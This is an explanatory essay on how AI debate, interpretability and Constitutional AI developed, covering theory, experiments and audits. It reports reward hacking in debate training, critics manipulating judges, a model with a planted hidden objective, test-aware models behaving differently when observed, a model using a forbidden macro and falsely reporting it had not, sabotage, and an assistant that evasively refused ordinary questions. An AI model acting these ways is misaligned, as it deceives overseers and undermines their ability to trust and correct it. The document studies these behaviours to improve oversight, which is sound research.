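One small example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes that nobody has found. The dishonest debater says that it has no such factors, picks some number X, and claims in support that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one of these two claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could find the factors by asking again with different values of X. Nobody has managed to find them, so the honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's correct proof that the number has factors, and the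 judge has trouble telling the two situations apart.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, since a judge might learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They worried more about the physics debates, where a dishonest debater could pick a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right and had about a 50 per cent chance of being true anyway. The debater argued for it, then did the same one level down. After enough repetitions, the debater was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support almost any answer. Spot checks are little help against this. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will miss it 99 per cent of the time.

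Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. It took an experiment to show that people could regularly construct such arguments in ordinary language, which made clear how much the gap in the theory mattered. Closing the gap required an idea the field lacked. More debaters or faster computers would not have helped, because a dishonest player could copy any move the rules gave an honest one.

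### New rules for the game

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the first repair in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, which lets an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a much more powerful dishonest opponent. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares this to making a programmer document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an AI can reach a conclusion by a short route, the version that people can follow may be far too long to write down.

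In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, Alice, the prover, again splits a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false part and just gives each part a probability. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give both of Alice's claims a probability of one half. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't reliably show that one of his probabilities is wrong. Her argument fails because it needs both claims to be true. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that Bob can play this way with computing power comparable to Alice's.

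Some honest arguments lose under these rules. If a conclusion depends on a hundred independent steps and Bob gives each a probability of 99 per cent, the conclusion has a probability of only 37 per cent. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions do not change much when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. Unstable arguments fail whether they are right or wrong, which is safer than letting wrong ones succeed. Stability was also hard to define, and the definition in the original preprint led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

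*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of arguments. Alice states which parts of her argument are true. Bob can either win the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a part to examine further.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If he makes ten independent draws, the chance that he misses every error is less than 6 per cent. If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 papers supported the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. He can object that this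 argument is too sensitive to a single error.

Li and her or his co-authors measure sensitivity with a number, ρ (rho), which is 4 in the case of the 66 papers.

When an argument has d layers of parts within parts, each attempt catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. An argument with three layers, where each claim splits into 99, has 970,299 final claims, but if ρ is 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie on each attempt. In an argument where all 99 steps must hold, as in a proof, ρ is 99, and sampling takes no less work than checking everything.

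The new guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also each player's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do substantially better as long as the theory treats human judgement as a black box, which returns answers but has no internal structure that a debater could use. All the earlier theory made that assumption. The next advance therefore has to drop it, but theorists do not yet have a replacement.

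### Early experiments

Experimenters needed a stand-in for a judge who faces a more capable AI. Many used reading comprehension questions about a story of several thousand words, which the debaters had read and the judge had not. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate such questions for one or two turns, and the debates did not make the judges more accurate.

A year later, Michael and colleagues had more success with stronger debaters. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from late 2024, they hired half of New York University's debate team. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story. Judges did significantly better than under consultancy, in which a single person argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

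Khan and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests with language models. As the debaters became better at winning, the judges became better at finding the truth. In consultancy, the judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. However, the AI judge in that comparison believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it would have with a more sceptical judge.

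In these successful experiments the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the benefit came from finding the relevant quotation. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic, with nothing hidden from them. Debate gave them small gains or none. That result mattered more for alignment, because people overseeing a very capable AI may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

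### What a critic has to offer

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed an answer, a critic that was free to agree or disagree commented on it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The researchers compared this setup with a form of consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

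| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judges in those two pairs also checked answers much less often after seeing a critique, and tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. A judge could gain without being good at the task itself. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles alone, yet it gained 14 points. Rebuttals made no measurable difference,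 so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The three that gained were also the most capable, and the researchers could not fully separate the critic's advantage from general ability. Their shorter account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, separates the pairs that gained from those that didn't by a threshold in the judge's capability. A simpler prompt also cut the large Qwen pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

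### The first successful training runs

The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, but most of these experiments only staged debates between models that were already trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) first demonstrated that full debate training reduces reward hacking. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters.

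The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The model being trained wrote a solution as the solver and an objection as the critic. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, not in training.

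Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments made to look like the judge's or the critic's words. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The peak was 74.7 per cent on held-out problems, against 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the true answers. The performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between the baseline and the best achievable result, was therefore

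(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45, or 45 per cent.

A gain of two points is small. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They ran the baseline three times, debate four times with varying settings, and training on true answers just once.

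The result's steadiness matters more than its peak. The baseline's 72.6 per cent is its peak during training, and a developer without the true answers would not know to stop there. Comparing peaks therefore makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice.

Early attempts failed. With no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The team solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. They also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the contest stable. The critic had to learn alongside the solver, since a fixed critic did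 no better than the baseline in preliminary tests. A competent team could find all these measures by trying things, so they count as execution of an idea that was already eight years old.

Debate training takes longer to reach its peak performance, partly because it uses a lower learning rate and partly because only about half of each batch trains the solver. The solver and critic can interfere with each other when they share one model, but separate models would need twice the memory. A word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

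The critiques were often poor. The critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge reject the solution. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it received more reward when the judge rejected them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate this to some extent, since developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. But they say the critic's behaviour does not inspire confidence, and they want to fix it.

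Two further tests suggest that the judge was a large part of the difficulty. In the first, the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and kept its responses under fifty words. A single critique then protected the judge much less, but letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge. In the second, they used the true answers to train the critic. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the truth.

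### Judges that debate does not help

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also in 2026, was less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. They suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, so Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting the length of its reasoning. That may be right, but nobody has tested it. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' own experiment also exploited the judge until they limited its words, so both experiments suggest that critics will do this unless the rules prevent it.

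In October, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When only one side argued, accuracy did not really change (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

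Debate helped these people, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than chance and would make a poor training signal. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3 per cent. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to about 79 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. These debaters had no debate training and had to defend assigned positions, so the findings do not contradict Google DeepMind's. The findings are still a concern because developers cannot rely on people to judge most training runs. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the pieces of words that models process).

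Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play the prover-estimator game. In theory, the estimator's probabilities should become accurate, and the prover should learn to exploit any that are not. Instead, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, the prover hardly changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou conclude that even when the rules make honesty the best strategy, training may not lead models to adopt it.

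That conclusion may well be correct, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The models had only about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the debates had few layers. If a model cannot break a question into relevant parts, an experiment using it cannot test a theory about how it will choose those parts.

### Has anyone used debate in production?

No laboratory appears to have reported using debate in production training. Google DeepMind's team presents its work as research and lists further problems to solve.

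The nearest case to debate in large-scale training comes from mathematics. Shao and colleagues (2025) used one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism, which Li and colleagues call "debate-like". Irving and colleagues had described this kind of criticism of criticism in 2018 as the route from ordinary feedback to debate. On a loose definition, part of the idea is therefore already used in large-scale training.

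### What took eight years

For roughly the first five years, the main obstacle was that models could not argue well enough. The best evidence is a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, in which debate helped judges when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues got good results from language models soon afterwards with careful prompting, so poor execution may explain some of GPT-4's failure. But it is hard to see how prompting could have produced a useful debate from the models of 2018.

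Execution probably accounts for most of the time between 2024 and 2026. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* thought that models were still not very good at debating or judging, and that a competitive result would need the kind of investment that companies had put into RLHF. Google DeepMind had capable models and a full training system for its study, and still needed several rounds of adjustment. Better models also helped, so engineering cannot account for all of the two years.

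The missing theory delayed the August result little, if at all, because that experiment used one solution, one critique and one verdict, and none of the rules theorists had invented since 2020. Theory matters much more for debate's original purpose of supervising systems far more capable than the judge. A critique of 100 words offers little protection against an argument with a thousand steps and one hidden flaw, and nobody has yet shown that the rules designed for such arguments work in training.

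Developers have also had little commercial reason to hurry. Where they have correct answers, they can train on them directly, which is simpler than debate and in this case gave better results. Debate would be most useful for tasks without such answers, including open-ended research and questions of judgement, but nobody has yet shown that training with debate works on those tasks.

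## What turned interpretability research into usable tools, and what still holds it back?

A judge in a debate sees only what the models write. Interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally, gives overseers another source of evidence, because researchers can record every number inside a model as it works. Until recently they could not tell what most of those numbers meant, but the sparse autoencoder has partly changed that. Its mathematics dates from the 1990s, and Anthropic took less than eight months to scale it up from a toy model to a commercial one. This is a strong example for people who think engineering is the limit, although it became weaker once researchers tried to use the results.

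### More concepts than neurons

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Many of these come from neurons, units that each output one number. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to interpret. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older image model, one neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

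The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in Hebrew, and each one has its own pattern of activity across many neurons.

An example with two neurons shows how this works. Suppose feature A has the pattern (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, the three patterns point 120 degrees apart. We measure a feature's strength by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adding the results. If only A is present, at strength 2, the activations are (2, 0), and the readings are 2 for A and −1 for B and C. Counting negative readings as zero gives the correct strengths, 2 for A and 0 for B and C.

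If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are only 0.5. Superposition therefore causes errors when features occur together. But if each feature appears independently in one input in a hundred, any given pair occurs together in only one in 10,000, so the extra feature rarely causes errors.

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to store more features than they had neurons. The networks stored only a few features when the features were common, but stored more when they were rare, in patterns that formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

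### The sparse autoencoder

An interpretability researcher faces the reverse problem. The activations are known, but the features and their patterns are not. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features out of a very large set, its dictionary. It takes a list of activations x, computes a strength f for each feature, and then tries to rebuild x from those strengths:

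f = max(0, W_e·x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d·f + b_d

W_e and W_d are tables of adjustable numbers, and b_e and b_d are lists of adjustable constants. Each column of W_d is the pattern of one feature. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σf

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of all the feature strengths. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and the result would be no easier to read than the neurons. The patterns also need a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the patterns huge.

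Suppose the dictionary contains the three patterns above, x is (2, 0) and λ is 0.1. The three patterns add up to zero, so several combinations rebuild x perfectly. Using A at strength 2 gives a loss of 0.2, while using A at strength 3 with B and C at strength 1 gives 0.5. Training therefore favours the simpler description. The loss is lowest with A at strength 1.95, where the error of 0.0025 and the penalty of 0.195 add up to 0.1975, slightly less than 0.2. This tendency to understate strengths is a defect of the method, and Google DeepMind published two variants in 2024 meant to remove it.

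The autoencoder numbers the features but doesn't name them, so a person or a language model has to guess what each one means from the passages that activate it most. Researchers can check a guess by artificially increasing the feature's activation and watching how the model's output changes.

### Why did nobody do this sooner?

Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the basic method in 1996 as a model of vision in the brain. They looked for a set of patterns that could rebuild small patches of nature photographs using only a few at a time. The patterns they found were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

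Others applied sparse coding to language before 2023, but few alignment researchers took it up. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used it to separate the senses of words such as "tie" within the lists of numbers that represent them. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and three colleagues, including Olshausen, applied it to BERT, an early transformer.

Interpretability researchers had probably lacked a clear statement of the problem. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars could be a sign of bad training, or of bad tools for studying it. A method that unpacks neurons is only worth running if one suspects that the network has packed several features into them. This packing is called superposition, and it counts as an idea by the test of whether a competent team would get there by tuning. The method followed quickly once the idea was on paper. Elhage and colleagues already mentioned sparse coding as a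 possible remedy, and within months Lee Sharkey and colleagues had tried sparse autoencoders on artificial data. In the autumn of 2023, two groups, one including Hoagy Cunningham and the other at Anthropic, independently published results on language models.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, examined a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The team trained autoencoders on 8 billion data points, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One version split the layer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge rated the features as much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which. In its announcement, the team wrote that for the first time the next main obstacle seemed to be "engineering rather than science".

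### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Anthropic reported building dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was selling at the time. In its announcement, Anthropic described both the engineering challenge of running the computation on many processors at once and the scientific risk that large models would turn out to work differently from small ones.

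The dictionaries became too large for one GPU (the type of processor that runs AI models). Each feature needs a row in one table and a column in the other. The largest dictionary for the one-layer model therefore had 2 × 512 × 131,072, or 134 million, numbers, which fit easily on one GPU. Anthropic has not published the length of Sonnet's activation lists. If it were 5,000, a dictionary of 34 million features would need 340 billion numbers, nearly twice as many as GPT-3. At two bytes each, they would take up 680 gigabytes, while a top GPU of the time held about 80.

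Members of the team later discussed this work on video. According to Strad's written summary, they found the autoencoder's mathematics simple but the distributed infrastructure hard, starting with how to divide the autoencoder's numbers among GPUs.

Shuffling the data was another problem. Activations from the same document resemble each other, so training works badly unless they are mixed first. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's article "The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability", gives the size of the data as 100 terabytes. The team's first program read the entire data set to produce each shuffled chunk, which eventually took days. If each chunk held 100 gigabytes, for example, the program would have to read the data 1,000 times, or 100,000 terabytes in all. The replacement worked in passes. A program can, for instance, assign each record to a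 random pile and then shuffle each pile in memory, which requires reading the data only twice, or 200 terabytes in all.

None of this is conceptually deep, and a competent team would find it by trial and error. The researchers knew for some time that the shuffle was slow. By Strad's account, they rewrote it only when it was delaying their experiments enough to justify the effort, and they considered judging which code would last one of the more important skills in the job. They also needed a separate system to search 100 million data points for the examples that best illustrated each of the millions of features.

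Anthropic's interpretability team was small for this amount of work. Anthropic (2024) reported that it had 17 people in April of that year, after ten hires in 2023, and estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. But the company already had the expertise and machines to train Claude, and much of that carried over to interpretability. As in model training, it also tuned its methods on small runs and used the results to predict how a large run would go.

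The method worked on Sonnet. One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages. When the researchers amplified it, Claude said its physical form was the bridge. Another feature responded to scam emails, and amplifying it made Claude write one even though it had been trained to refuse.

This part of the history supports the engineering view about as well as a single case can. The concept barely changed between October and May, and Anthropic got the result by adding engineers, compute and infrastructure. The engineering also could not be done just once. Goodfire, an interpretability company, later had to modify the software that runs Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Such software constantly merges requests from different users to keep the processors busy, so there is no simple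 place to copy the activations from.

### What the larger dictionaries missed

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic found features for only about 60 per cent of them in its largest dictionary, which had 34 million features. Training adds a feature only where it lowers the average error, and a rare concept hardly affects that average. About 65 per cent of the features in that dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. According to Anthropic, finding all of the model's features with the same technique would take far more compute than training the model did.

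The reconstructions were also less accurate than they looked. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested a harsher measure, based on how much worse a model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations at one layer. The measure is how much compute it would take to train a model that bad from scratch. For the best autoencoders then available, this was usually less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original compute. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that converting the loss in performance to compute is hard to do properly, that autoencoders might be useful anyway, and that nobody really knew how to evaluate them.

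Critics also asked what the features were useful for. *EIS XIII* (2024) compared the Sonnet paper with ten predictions its author had published two weeks before the paper appeared. It said the paper contained "brilliant experiments" but did less than predicted, and suggested that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work does. That seems unfair, since Anthropic had correctly conceded in its announcement that it still had to show the features could improve safety.

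In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported how well sparse autoencoders and linear probes could tell from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. A linear probe, the standard tool for this task, is a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly always right, even on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. A detector that used one autoencoder feature did much worse. Combining about twenty features worked well on familiar kinds of prompt but less well on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had hoped readable features would help most. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

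Detection was a fair test of the practical claims made for autoencoders, and the probe, a much simpler method, did better. The autoencoder's features may still be useful, because they can reveal things nobody expected, whereas a probe needs labelled examples and so can find only what somebody has already thought to look for. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called the autoencoder a valuable tool.

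More engineering might not have changed the outcome, because several of the open problems are conceptual. Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Enlarging a dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and no theory determines the right number. The loss function rewards sparsity because sparse descriptions tend to be readable, but readable features aren't necessarily the units the network computes with. Some information may not be represented as a fixed pattern. Even a perfect list of features would not show how the model uses them. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (2025) calls for both conceptual and practical improvements.

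By the end of that year, DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, as described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team now picks problems where it has a comparative advantage and measures its progress on tasks that give empirical feedback.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

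Scaling up the autoencoder made sense only if superposition was the right explanation for the messy neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. The claim is awkward for the field because Cammarata helped produce the original evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They inferred that later neurons would recover the car feature from those neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this and knows of no other published example of the right kind.

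On this account, ordinary design faults made InceptionV1's later layers uninterpretable. When researchers first studied the model, they could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent are interpretable. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing of functions to how neurons develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", a combination that looks arbitrary to anyone who sees only the final result.

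According to the essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis, the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak responses are included. They are still far from the 2023 results. That year, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model a score of 0 out of 14, and researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Better tools and better models must both explain some of the difference, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

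Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether plain neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output, using no dictionary or labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

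If Cammarata is right, much of the engineering between 2023 and 2025 went into untangling networks that were not very tangled. The autoencoders did find real features, so the effort was not wasted, but an easier method may have been available. Finding it would have required more people to check an assumption that most of the field had accepted, rather than more engineers.

### Auditing models before release

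Interpretability became useful mainly through audits, which are searches for hidden problems in a model. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the secret objective of exploiting errors in the reward models used in RLHF. The training documents described 52 invented errors, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect its activations and training data as well as chat with it found the objective, but the fourth, which could only chat with it, did not.

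Sparse autoencoders helped in that test, but so did searching the training data for suspicious text, so the result is little evidence of how much interpretability adds. The test did show that auditors with enough access can find a problem they know nothing about beforehand.

The first well-known use of interpretability in a real release came in September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. During safety tests, the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. When Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed internal patterns associated with these remarks, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. The work answered a question that mattered for a release decision without first reverse-engineering the whole model. Nanda cites it in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about DeepMind's change of direction, as an influence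 on the team's thinking.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing methods could catch models it had trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that hides its intentions would be a harder test.

### Explanations in plain language

An expert still has to interpret a list of active features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". It announces a method that replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

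It uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. With h for the activations, z for the description and AR for the second copy, training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

This is the first term of the sparse autoencoder's loss. No penalty on features is needed, because all the information has to pass through a short text.

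The formula does not require the text to make sense, and the simplest version failed because the first copy, which had never received activations as input, wrote nonsense. The researchers solved this by first training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each set of activations. The reconstructions then accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations, and further training raised that to 60 to 80 per cent. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that the descriptions inherited some of their tone from this first step, so it would be a mistake to read too much into their resemblance to an inner monologue.

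Base-model capability matters much more here than it did for sparse autoencoders, because the tool consists of language models, which can only describe their own activations in a clear paragraph if they can write one. The idea also seems to have been easy to come up with by 2026, since another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a very similar method.

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another foreign language. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before any Russian appeared in the output, and they suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.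 During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a task that forbade macros and added a line to its script saying it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about doing so.

The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so training longer with the same procedure is unlikely to fix the problem.

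Researchers can check claims about the input text, but they can't look up whether a model really registered that it was in a test. The researchers instead changed the circumstances and checked whether the measurements moved in the expected direction. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. According to Dubach, signs of test awareness appeared in 26 per cent of transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

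The researchers also had AI agents use the tool to investigate the model with the planted objective from 2025. Dubach puts the agents' success rate at 12 to 15 per cent, four to five times that of the baselines. They could succeed without access to the training data, which earlier methods had needed. This is progress, but agents that miss the problem at least 85 per cent of the time cannot certify that a model is safe.

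### Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed for a complete account of how models work. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

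DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, after its main tool lost to a simple probe. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand. AI systems, Claude among them, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Models were also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

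Interpretability researchers have plenty of new methods. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had reported in *Circuits Updates* an improved version that can directly replace the original. Engineering is still necessary, since every new frontier model needs its own tools and somebody has to run them at scale. But if an auditor gets three different readings from an autoencoder, a set of neurons and a written description, there is no established way to decide which is right, and a company deciding whether to release the model has to act on one of them.

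## Which techniques were adopted within months, and which never were?

Since 2022, developers have put several alignment methods into products within a year of publishing them, and sometimes before. Others have been slower. RLHF took ten years to go from a published concept to a product, and debate has not been used in one after eight. These slow cases may give a wrong impression of how alignment methods usually spread, because people remember them partly for the long wait.

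### Written principles in place of human labels

When Anthropic's workers compared answers for harmfulness to provide data for RLHF, they rewarded evasive ones. As a result, the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced these workers with a language model and a "constitution" of 16 short principles.

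In the first stage of the method, a model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, then criticises and rewrites its answer four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. A base model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model judges which one fits a principle better. The training data combines 182,831 of these AI judgements about harm with 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF.

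The method still needed tuning. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, it was nearly certain every time, so the researchers limited its stated probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60 per cent preference means the two answers' rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4 points, compared with 4.6 points for a 99 per cent preference. The limit gave the language model less to gain from extreme answers, but models that trained for too long still told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

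Human judges found the finished model less harmful than the RLHF models and hardly ever evasive. The comparison was a little unfair to the older method, because the judges were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question, whereas the people who had labelled the RLHF data were not.

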